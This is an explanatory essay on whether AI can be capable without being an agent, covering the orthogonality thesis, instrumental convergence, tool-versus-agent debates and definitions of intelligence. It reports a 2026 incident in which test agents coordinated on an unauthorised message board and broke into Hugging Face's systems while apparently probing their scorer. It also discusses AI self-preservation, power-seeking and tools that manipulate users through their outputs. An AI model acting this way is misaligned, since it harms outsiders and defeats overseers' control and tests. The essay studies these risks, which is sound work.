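# Intelligence, Final Goals and Agency: Whether AI Can Be Capable Without Being an Agent

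## What intelligence, goals and agency mean here

A navigation program works out the fastest way to the airport and displays it on a screen. A self-driving car may run the same calculation with the same data and then drive there. The two can be equally good at finding routes, but the program's user can follow, change or ignore the route, while the car turns, brakes and reroutes without waiting for anyone's approval.

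AI researchers would call the car an agent, meaning roughly a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. Many of the arguments that advanced AI could escape human control are about agents, and some assume that a machine able to do what people do must be an agent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Whether a system could be highly intelligent with no goals of its own is a different question, and answering it requires some definitions.

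### Intelligence and goals

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Bostrom uses it for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. A system that finds brilliant ways to do something pointless or cruel still counts as intelligent in this instrumental sense, even if it lacks wisdom or moral insight. The system doesn't need a goal of its own, because the end can come from outside. The navigation program, for example, finds means to an end that its user picks, and it would work just as well for a user who wanted the coast road.

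A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means to another goal. If a self-driving car's final goal is to reach the airport, then charging the battery and getting into the left-hand lane are instrumental goals. The instrumental goals change with circumstances, while the final goal stays the same. For example, if the motorway is closed, the car may no longer need to be in the left-hand lane, but it is still trying to reach the airport.

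How long a goal lasts also matters. A supplied goal is a target that a user or another program gives a system for one task, such as reaching the airport by nine o'clock, and it ends with the task. A standing goal is one that the system keeps across queries and situations. If a program runs a taxi fleet and routes every car, all day, to raise the company's takings, then raising takings is its standing goal, and reaching each passenger's destination is a supplied goal. People who say that an AI system "has a goal" often don't say which kind they mean.

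### Tools, predictors and autonomy

A tool computes and displays results, leaving its user to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), part of a critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a reader, including the likely results of the best action and some alternatives that also score well, while the agent carries out the best action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

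Karnofsky thought that most software of the time allowed this separation, but he was less confident that intelligence always does. Neural networks give some reason for his caution. A chess program that searches a tree of possible moves can show its user a list of scored options. A chess network that proposes a move directly from learned patterns may have no such list. The user can still reject the move, so proposing and executing remain separate, but the user may lose the explanation that made Karnofsky's tool so easy to check.

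A predictor is a system trained to say what is true or likely. Its training rewards accurate answers, regardless of their effects. A published election forecast may sway voters, for example, but the system that produced it is still a predictor because it was not rewarded for swaying them.

Autonomy means acting over many steps without a human approving each one. It is easy to confuse with having standing goals, but a system can have either without the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes systems known as language agents, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model (a program that learned to continue text) draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. Such a system can run unattended for a long time on a goal it was given that day. A program could also keep one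 goal for years and need human approval for every step.

### Three components of agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, split agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and treated each as a matter of degree. They wanted to design a powerful AI, called Scientist AI, that would not be an agent, so they needed to know which parts of agency to leave out.

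They use "intelligence" to mean the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes reasoning. Bostrom uses the word in a similar way but puts more emphasis on ends.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. Bengio and colleagues give the idealised example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be as intelligent as anyone but cannot act on the world at all. A program on a sealed computer still has some affordances, because its operators read what it prints. Internet access gives it many more. Bengio and colleagues doubt that being confined to the internet is much of a restriction, given what human hackers manage to do and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

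Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. One standard approach from decision theory treats a system as a rational agent if it behaves as though it chose whatever best served its preferences, given its beliefs. This is too broad on its own because, as Karnofsky noted, one can fit a set of preferences to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps. Bengio and colleagues use a more specific criterion, that a goal-directed system breaks the symmetry between two outcomes in its environment by favouring one, all else equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. "Prefers" here means that the program selects moves for the outcomes they lead to, and that a programmer could have built the same machinery to try to lose. It need not imply any feeling.

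Their contrasting case is a classifier trained only on likelihood, which prefers nothing. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the classifier estimates whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If a share q of the images of some kind do show a fracture, and the classifier reports the probability p for all of them, its average score is

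q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. If 70% of such images show fractures, the best possible answer is 70%. The data settle it, and there is nothing left over for a preference to decide. Now let the designer count fractures double. The first term becomes 2q log p, the best answer moves to 2q/(1 + q), and the classifier should report about 82% for the same images. The extra 12 points come from a decision that fractures matter more, and Bengio and colleagues accordingly say that a classifier weighted in this way does have a preference.

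That last example fits their definition rather loosely. If goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its outputs because they lead to a preferred outcome, the chess program has a lot of it, because its moves depend on what they lead to. The weighted classifier has almost none. It leans towards one answer, but not because of what will happen when a doctor reads it.

Language models can be goal-directed or not. Bengio and colleagues class a model trained only to match the distribution of human text as not goal-directed, like the unweighted classifier. Developers then usually make it goal-directed by training it further on instructions and human ratings. Even without that training, if a user writes a goal into the input, the model will produce what a person with that goal would plausibly write.

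The components vary separately, so a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A chess program is strongly goal-directed and very intelligent within its game, but its affordances are limited to legal moves. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Which components an AI needs to be capable is a separate and much less settled question.

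### The argument that capable AI is dangerous

The definitions matter because of an argument that, in simplified form, runs as follows:

1. Very capable AI systems will be agents.
2. An agent's final goals may be almost anything, however intelligent the agent is.
3. Most final goals give an agent reasons to seek power and to avoid being shut down.
4. So very capable AI systems are dangerous.

In a more careful version of the argument, Tarsney adds that developers would find it hard to be confident, before deploying a system, that they had trained such tendencies out of it, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be a catastrophic risk. He does not defend the whole argument and is unsure how much weight it deserves.

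Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reasons to seek power. Bostrom argues, for example, that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. Similar reasoning applies to keeping its goals unchanged and gathering resources. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, much less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. His paper examines the leading defences of the claim about disempowerment,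 both informal arguments and mathematical theorems, and finds that none establishes it. This leaves open whether such agents would be dangerous anyway.

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. So in this case the agents did pursue what was useful to them, and they harmed outsiders in doing so, though on a far smaller scale than Thorstad has in mind.

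All of this reasoning is about agents, and Tarsney's model makes that restriction explicit. He models an agent choosing between branches of a decision tree, where each branch leaves open certain lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). He draws the agent's preferences at random, to represent ignorance of its goals, and proves that if one branch offers every lottery the other does and some more, the agent is more likely to take it. Real options rarely line up this way, and he concludes that the result may predict little except where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. He also assigns zero probability to preferences that rate every outcome the same, because a system with such preferences has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. The theorem depends on this assumption, because if every outcome has the same value, so does every lottery, and in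 this model the system has no reason to prefer staying on to being switched off, or to seek anything else.

### The premise at issue

The argument therefore depends on its opening premise, that very capable systems will be agents. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the people most worried about AI had offered practically no public argument for this premise. He pointed to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, an early source for instrumental convergence. The paper defines an artificial intelligence as having "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", which assumes the premise.

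The premise that capable systems will be agents can mean that people will choose to build them that way, or that they must be agents because nothing else could do the work. There is a good case for the first claim. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out, begins by claiming only that powerful agentic systems will become feasible and that there will be strong incentives to build them. Bengio and colleagues also think that commercial and military competition favours more autonomous systems. Tarsney accepts the first claim as likely but calls the second "not at all obvious". The difference matters for policy as well as philosophy, because a society could in principle have capable AI without agents only if agency is a choice.

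The orthogonality thesis does not settle the claim of necessity, which is that capability requires having goals at all. The thesis is that capability does not fix which goals a system has, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would not be bound to care about human welfare, for instance. One can accept this in full and still either accept or reject the claim of necessity. Typing "hospital" instead of "airport" changes the navigation system's goal and leaves its skill intact. To test whether the skill requires a goal at all, one would instead disconnect the route-finder from the steering wheel.

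The second question also depends on what "having goals" means. If it means needing a target for each task, the navigation program qualifies, and the answer is an uninteresting yes. The answer is far from clear if it means keeping goals from one task to the next. Supplied goals can also be harmful in some settings. Staying switched on does little to serve a target that lapses when the route appears on the screen, but in a system that works unattended for days, a supplied goal can have many of the same effects as one kept between tasks. As far as anyone has reported, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had only been given a test to pass.

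## What the orthogonality thesis says, and what it leaves open about systems without goals

Suppose a navigation program has found three routes to the airport. The toll road takes 30 minutes and costs 6 dollars, the main road takes 40 minutes and is free, and the coast road is free and scenic but takes 55 minutes. Which one is best depends on what the user cares about. The toll road saves ten minutes for 6 dollars, so it beats the main road only for someone who values time at more than 60 cents a minute. The table gives each route's total cost in dollars under three scoring rules, where the lowest total is best.

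| Route | 1 dollar a minute | 50 cents a minute | 50 cents a minute, 10 dollars off for scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 36.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| Main road | 40.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Coast road | 55.00 | 27.50 | 17.50 |
| Winner | Toll road | Main road | Coast road |

Each rule produces a different route, though the map, the travel times and the procedure for finding the lowest total stay the same. The orthogonality thesis extends this observation from route-finding to intelligence in general.

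### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point stands for a logically possible agent, and he holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi forever, as its only final goal. He suggests that people find such a machine hard to imagine because they know only human minds, which are a small part of the range of possible minds.

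He adds some qualifications. An agent with little memory could not hold a very complicated goal, such as a routing rule that weighed the tastes of every passenger it had carried. A goal may also need to be connected to an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's goal. If a line of code favours scenery but the route search never reads it, the program doesn't have scenery as a goal. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligent machine would find it easy to give it a goal of their choosing.

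The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that these qualifications defeat the thesis. Limited memory rules out every goal too complex for the agent to grasp, and logic and physics rule out the lasting pursuit of goals that undermine themselves, so large regions of the graph are empty. The post also points out that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but people mostly use the thesis to warn that a machine's intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. That warning requires only some points on the graph where intelligence is high and the goal is alien or harmful. The gaps do not remove those points, and the post accepts that goals could vary much more than human experience suggests.

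### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A driver may believe that the coast road is beautiful, but she won't take it for that reason unless she also wants to see beautiful things. If Hume was right, one objection to orthogonality fails, namely that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that those beliefs would force certain motives on it.

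Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume's view, which is controversial. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, any one of three possibilities Bostrom mentions would be enough to save the thesis. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, like a driver who believes she ought to save the 6 dollars but takes the toll road because she is late. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs. Or a machine might be so unlike a human being that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, but its makers could still direct it at any goal.

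Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, draws a more modest lesson from Hume. Some statements, such as "the coast road takes 55 minutes", involve no judgment of better or worse, and we can establish them from observation and other facts of the same kind. A system can therefore be good at working out facts however it later ranks actions to choose between them.

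Arbital tests this reasoning with a parody, which argues that if there are so many possible minds that some must care only about paperclips, there should also be some that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps there are, but false arithmetic makes a mind less capable in a way that an odd preference does not. A navigation program that adds up travel times wrongly will give bad advice under all three scoring rules, whereas one that scores routes by their scenery can add as well as any other.

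### Armstrong's narrower version

The Oxford researcher Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to consult. He also makes no claim about whether goals and intelligence can vary freely over time in a single mind. He then argues in three steps that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other final goal.

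Armstrong starts with agents that exist only in theory. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. Because the definition works for any reward, it works for any measurable goal. Nobody could build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking a similar agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who disagrees has to say that there is some goal no efficient machine could pursue. Armstrong thinks this would imply, among other things, that a rich and determined human society could not achieve that goal either, since a society is also a system that pursues goals.

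Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he assumes that people who could build such a machine could give it any goal that some human has had. People also work hard at almost anything when paid or threatened, and this doesn't make them less intelligent. He suggests combining the worker and the paymaster in one machine. If the paymaster part rewards the worker part for finding scenic routes, the machine as a whole pursues scenic routes.

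For superhuman machines, Armstrong argues mainly against convergence, the idea that every superintelligence humans could create would end up with one of a few goals. He thinks it very unlikely that a builder with any other goal would fail to pass it on, even after foreseeing the problem and trying to prevent it. He also argues from oracles, superintelligent machines that accurately answer questions about the world. A human-level agent could ask an oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its own goal, whatever that was. The pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal, so if orthogonality is false, nobody can build an oracle.

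The argument gets weaker as it moves toward machines that people might build. The step about AIXI is close to true by definition. For buildable machines, Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals, and he says his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it. One of them relies on a committee of human-level AIs to check a superintelligence's work, and he admits it fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

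### Objections to the thesis

Bostrom's claim is much weaker than saying that intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated, though the word "orthogonal" can suggest that. All three scoring rules work with both good and bad search software, but nearly all the best navigation programs might still minimise travel time, because most customers want to arrive quickly and their money pays for better software. Someone who knew only that a program was excellent could then guess its scoring rule with some confidence.

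Intelligence and goals may be similarly related among the AI systems that people actually build, for example if developers want safe products and succeed in making them. Bostrom expects some relation, since he thinks an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human values. Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligences must share a few goals, but his arguments don't rule out a strong tendency toward such goals. The thesis therefore supports the claim that a capable machine could have terrible goals, but it doesn't establish how likely this is. Estimating that probability would require evidence about how developers train their systems and what the training produces.

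A second objection is that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument depends on machines being clever enough to defeat humanity, and we naturally think of such machines as intelligent in a broad sense that includes asking whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis uses only the narrow, instrumental sense. The argument is invalid if it switches between senses, but if it keeps to the narrow one, the objector can ask why narrow skill would be enough to defeat humanity.

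Arbital replies that the label "intelligent" makes no practical difference. A machine that could build Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures that capture a star's energy) would be just as powerful if philosophers declined to call it intelligent. The reply is right about the label, but it assumes that skill at finding means to an end is enough for such feats.

Arbital also addresses what happens when an agent does examine its goals. In its example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he judges the pill by the values he has now. A program that could rewrite its own scoring rule would be in a similar position. Suppose it counts each minute as a dollar and considers switching to the rule that favours scenery. Under the new rule it would take the coast road, which costs 55 dollars by the present rule instead of 36, so it would keep the present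 rule. An agent can evidently examine its goals in this sense without changing them. But the objector may mean a different kind of examination. A person who wonders whether her career was worthwhile is not usually judging it by the standards that led her into it.

Other objections to the orthogonality thesis start from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Moral realism alone is compatible with the thesis, because a machine might know the moral facts and not care about them. The conflict arises when moral realism is combined with the view that anyone who fully understands what is right must be motivated by it, which Arbital calls universalist moral internalism. If both views were true, a superintelligence would come to understand morality, along with everything else, and start to behave well.

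Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at finding means to its ends while lacking whatever faculty a full understanding of morality requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning.

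Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so it could hold even if, as a realist might argue, a mind general enough to master physics and mathematics would probably master ethics too. Others have stated the thesis in ways that are more open to this objection. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes a summary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research group that Karnofsky criticised, and this summary includes the claim that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the summary too full of jargon to judge.

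Universalist internalism would also count against the idea of a capable system with no goals. If understanding a moral fact were enough to create a motive, a system that began with no goals would acquire one as soon as it understood enough. Bostrom's reply applies here too, since a system without the relevant faculty could keep learning facts without ever acquiring the motive.

Finally, some critics think competition would eliminate certain goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, argues that we should not expect a brilliant paperclip maximiser to last, though it accepts that one is possible and that intelligence does not bring kindness. Where agents compete and rewrite themselves, an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep redefining them in terms of whatever physics it discovers, while its rivals put the same effort into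 becoming more capable. The essay concludes that agents that value intelligence for its own sake would eventually win.

An agent with a stupid goal might have to win only once, if it could then stop any rival from arising, and the essay accepts that this is a strong objection. It answers that holding on to power forever would take constant thought. But an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. As Arbital notes, a paperclip maximiser has reason to do science if science leads to more paperclips. A reader of the essay also pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete very smart ones. The essay reports no experiments, but it lists findings that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their original training targets as their understanding of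 the world changed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a related doubt about Arbital's strong form of the thesis, the claim that pursuing a goal intelligently is no harder than the goal itself makes it. In a comment on the entry, he suggested that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a fundamental advantage. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, and that most of the plausible ways it could fail would be bad for humans.

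This kind of selection acts on agents that are trying to persist. It does not act on a route-finder that stops when its user closes the laptop, but the companies that sell route-finders do compete, and their competition may favour agents.

### Systems that are not on the graph

These defenders and critics mostly discuss systems that already have goals. Bostrom's graph contains only agents. Armstrong writes in a note, "We need to assume it has goals, of course", and counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens would count. Arbital's entry defines "agent" very broadly but is still about agents.

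According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with any final goal. This could be true even if no system could be highly intelligent without having some final goal. Similarly, an author can write a book of any length in any language, but it doesn't follow that she can write one in no language. The thesis therefore cannot settle whether intelligence requires having a goal.

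The navigation program shows two quite different ways of having no goal. Suppose a programmer replaces its scoring rule with one that gives every route a score of zero. The search can no longer rank the routes, so it may return whichever comes first in its list. Better software wouldn't produce a better answer, because the rule scores every answer the same. An agent that was indifferent to everything would be similarly useless, which may be why people imagine that an intelligence without goals would do nothing.

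Now suppose that the programmer removes the scoring rule and leaves a program that only predicts arrival times. For a driver who sets off at 8:00, it gives 8:30 by the toll road, 8:40 by the main road and 8:55 by the coast road. The program doesn't rank the routes and has no preference among outcomes, but it can still be more or less skilled at predicting. A version that takes account of school traffic, for instance, will be more accurate than one that doesn't.

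This small example doesn't show that everything people mean by intelligence could work this way. Bostrom's definition covers planning as well as prediction, and a plan needs something to aim at. There are also biological arguments that living things could not be intelligent at all without values.

Armstrong argues that if an oracle is possible, then so is a superintelligent agent with almost any goal. Because this argument assumes that an oracle is possible, it doesn't show that a system can be capable without having goals. Someone who thought that only agents could answer hard questions might accept the orthogonality thesis in full and still say that an oracle would have to be an agent, perhaps one whose final goal was to answer questions well.

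### Separating the calculation from the action

An argument for capable systems without goals needs a further premise. Karnofsky offered one in 2012 when he claimed that programmers can usually separate working out the best action from carrying it out. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he gives an intuitive reason to expect this to remain true of very intelligent machines. Intelligence seems to him to involve considering possible actions and scoring each one before acting. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its leading candidates with their scores.

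Some people objected that a machine must act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that his tool takes its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can show what it would collect and why, and people can decide whether to let it.

The advantage is clearest when the highest-scoring plan is terrible. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" that comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, a person reads both plans before anything happens.

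In a long reply later in 2012, Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, pointing out that most software doesn't make suggestions to anyone. A car's stability control, for example, doesn't require the driver's permission. Engineers could make it display a recommendation instead, but the car might go off the road before the driver had read it. So calculation and execution can be separable in principle even when separating them would defeat the system's purpose.

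Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky had made the display step sound too simple. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by showing a tree of billions of continuations, which no human could check. If a program is instead asked for plans that the user can understand, it may be selecting what it displays for its effect on the user. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will soon die of it, he takes his own life in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists similar worries about question-answering systems, including that their answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions.

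These failures can occur only if a program chooses its outputs for their effects. The arrival-time program would not do this if its makers trained it only on records of past journeys, because nothing it displays can change a journey that is already over. It might start to if they rewarded it for accuracy on live journeys and let it learn which announcements made the traffic more predictable. So a program that only displays information is not necessarily a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a tool has no instruction to maximise anything through its display. But he did not explain how to ensure this in a program that learns its behaviour from data.

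So far the dispute is about how hard it would be to build a safe tool. The two sides were closer than they seemed on whether one is possible. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's full critique, a commenter attributed to the institute the view that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Someone who replied rejected that view, arguing instead that the mathematics of a safe tool would not be much easier to get right than that of a safe agent, but did not completely deny that a tool might be safer.

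In an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes and calls vague, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. This is the argument that bears most directly on whether an AI can be capable without having goals. Route planning shows why a program might need to decide how to think. A street grid ten blocks by ten has 184,756 routes between opposite corners that never double back, and no program could check every route across a real city, so it has to decide which partial routes are worth extending. A program with only three routes to consider could list them all.

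Yudkowsky's 2012 reply explains how a designer might handle this. A standard method called A* search repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of

cost so far + estimated cost of the rest.

Multiplying the estimate by a weight greater than one usually makes the search faster, but the program may miss the fastest route. If the unweighted estimate is never too high, the route it finds will take no longer than the fastest route's time multiplied by the weight. With a weight of 1.5, the program could return a route that takes up to 45 minutes when the fastest takes 30. It might recommend the main road to someone who had asked for the fastest way, because its answer depends on the search method as well as the goal.

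Harder problems require more than a clever search of a map. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. To improve on human solutions to such problems, a machine would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would have to choose what to investigate, and Arbital grants that choosing which experiments to run, or which questions to devote computing power to, seems to require some kind of ordering.

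Yudkowsky argues well that a hard calculation contains choices and that something has to rank the options, but the ranking need not outlast the question. A* ranks partial routes by how promising they are as answers to the user's request, then discards that ranking and makes another when the user requests something else. This is at most a supplied goal. Yudkowsky's argument would establish a need for standing goals only if the most demanding intellectual work required a system that kept its own agenda from one problem to the next. He did not claim to have proved that it does. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself.

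## The claim that only agents can do what humans do

The claim that only agents can do what humans do has several versions, which differ in how much they rule out and in what "cannot" means when people say that a system cannot do something. Evidence against one version may not count against the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that a system that isn't an agent can't do anything that takes human intelligence. This is hard to defend, because navigation programs and much more impressive systems do work that used to take human thought. A weaker version is that there is at least one kind of intellectual work, perhaps original research, that no non-agent could do. The weakest version is that no single non-agent could do all the intellectual work that humans do. This could be true even if every task had its own non-agent that could do it, with one program to read X-rays, another to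 translate novels and another to prove theorems.

The claim that non-agents cannot do what humans do may mean that it is impossible in principle, or that it is possible but nobody will manage to build such a system in practice. It may also mean that non-agents can do the work but will lose out to agents that do it faster or more cheaply. Sailing ships can still carry cargo across the Atlantic, for example, but steamships took almost all of that trade.

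Some human activities also consist of acting. A program that never controls a car can't, by definition, drive one. The claim is interesting only if it covers the thinking that goes into driving, such as choosing a route or predicting what a cyclist will do.

### The argument from the meaning of intelligence

One argument tries to settle the matter by definition:

1. To be intelligent is to be able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
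2. Only an agent has goals to achieve.
3. So only an agent can be intelligent.

The first premise comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who looked for what well-known definitions of human intelligence have in common. They put the result in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

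Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the system's overall score. Legg and Hutter treat the system, π, as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the system has seen and done so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the system can expect to collect in that environment. The Σ adds up the results over every such environment that a computer could simulate.

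In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one lands heads half the time, so a player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so a player who notices the bias and switches to guessing two will earn twice as much as one who keeps guessing one. A system that adapts like this across many environments gets a high score.

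The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Under this weighting, a system that excelled at very simple games and failed at anything as complicated as running a hospital could outscore a system with the opposite strengths. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and decision making but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, also grant in *From AGI to ASI* that nobody can compute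 the score exactly.

Even if we accept the measure, the second premise is a problem. In the coin game, the environment rewards correct guesses, and the goal doesn't have to appear anywhere else. Legg and Hutter included rewards so that an examiner could tell a system what to aim at without using language, much as trainers use treats with dogs. An "agent" in their sense is little more than something that produces outputs. They allow π to be almost anything, including a program that prints the digits of a number or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, and they say they would also like to measure the intelligence of classification systems and prediction algorithms.

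The measure even gives some systems lower scores for having goals of their own. Bostrom's superintelligent sand-counter would score low if it ignored the rewards and kept counting, however intelligently it did so.

Anyone can check the arrival-time program's forecasts against a clock, and drivers can use them to decide when to leave. This counts against Legg and Hutter's remark that if something were intelligent but had no objective, its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Checking the forecasts requires a standard of accuracy, but that standard can be the driver's rather than the program's.

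Prediction alone isn't enough in every environment. The player's guesses don't affect the coins, but a system playing chess has to choose moves. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, combines a predictor with a planner that uses the predictions to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues cite recent theoretical work suggesting that the predictor could in principle handle most of the hard part, with planning added on top. If this is also true of systems that people can build, a non-agent could contain most of what makes an agent intelligent.

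The orthogonality thesis fits the measure well, because the formula separates the system from its reward, as Bostrom separates intelligence from final goals. But the reply to the argument holds even without the thesis, because the goal may be the examiner's rather than the system's. In any case, as Arbital pointed out, the label doesn't change what a machine can do.

### The argument from biology

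A second argument starts from the difference between organisms and machines, and concludes that some things are impossible for any algorithm, even in principle:

1. Living things continually rebuild themselves, and they die if they stop.
2. Because they can die, some things are good or bad for them, so they have goals of their own.
3. Only a system with goals of its own can work out what is relevant in a world where nobody has listed the possibilities in advance.
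4. Human intelligence depends on working out what is relevant.
5. Algorithms don't rebuild themselves and have no goals of their own, so no algorithm can do everything that human intelligence can.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argued that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, developed the argument and applied it to every organism, including bacteria. For example, a paramecium, a single cell, has to drill through water as if it were thick syrup. A porpoise barely notices the thickness but has to deal with how water flows around its body. What is relevant about water therefore depends on the organism as well as the water. They argue that an algorithm never has to work out what is relevant, because it works in a "small world" where its programmers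 have already defined what the symbols mean and which problems it can solve.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, emphasise new uses for things. A brick can hold a door open, keep a tarpaulin in place or warm a bed, and nobody could list all its uses in advance, because some depend on things that don't exist yet. Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't handle such uses and that AI research in its present algorithmic form can't produce artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, had already argued that mathematicians can't describe these uses with set theory.

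*Emergence of Organisms* describes robots that sweep a floor with bumps near the charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it reaches the sockets faster. No designer had listed a dent as an aid to navigation. This is a good example of an unforeseen use, but the robot benefits from the dent without wanting anything. If its software strengthened whatever behaviour led to quicker charging, the robot could also learn to exploit the dent, without anyone having to list it.

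More generally, a fixed program can produce outputs that nobody listed in advance. For example, a program can find any route across a street grid without anyone having typed in every route. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the map and the rules already contain these routes implicitly. This is true, but the alphabet contains every English novel in the same sense, and people still write new ones.

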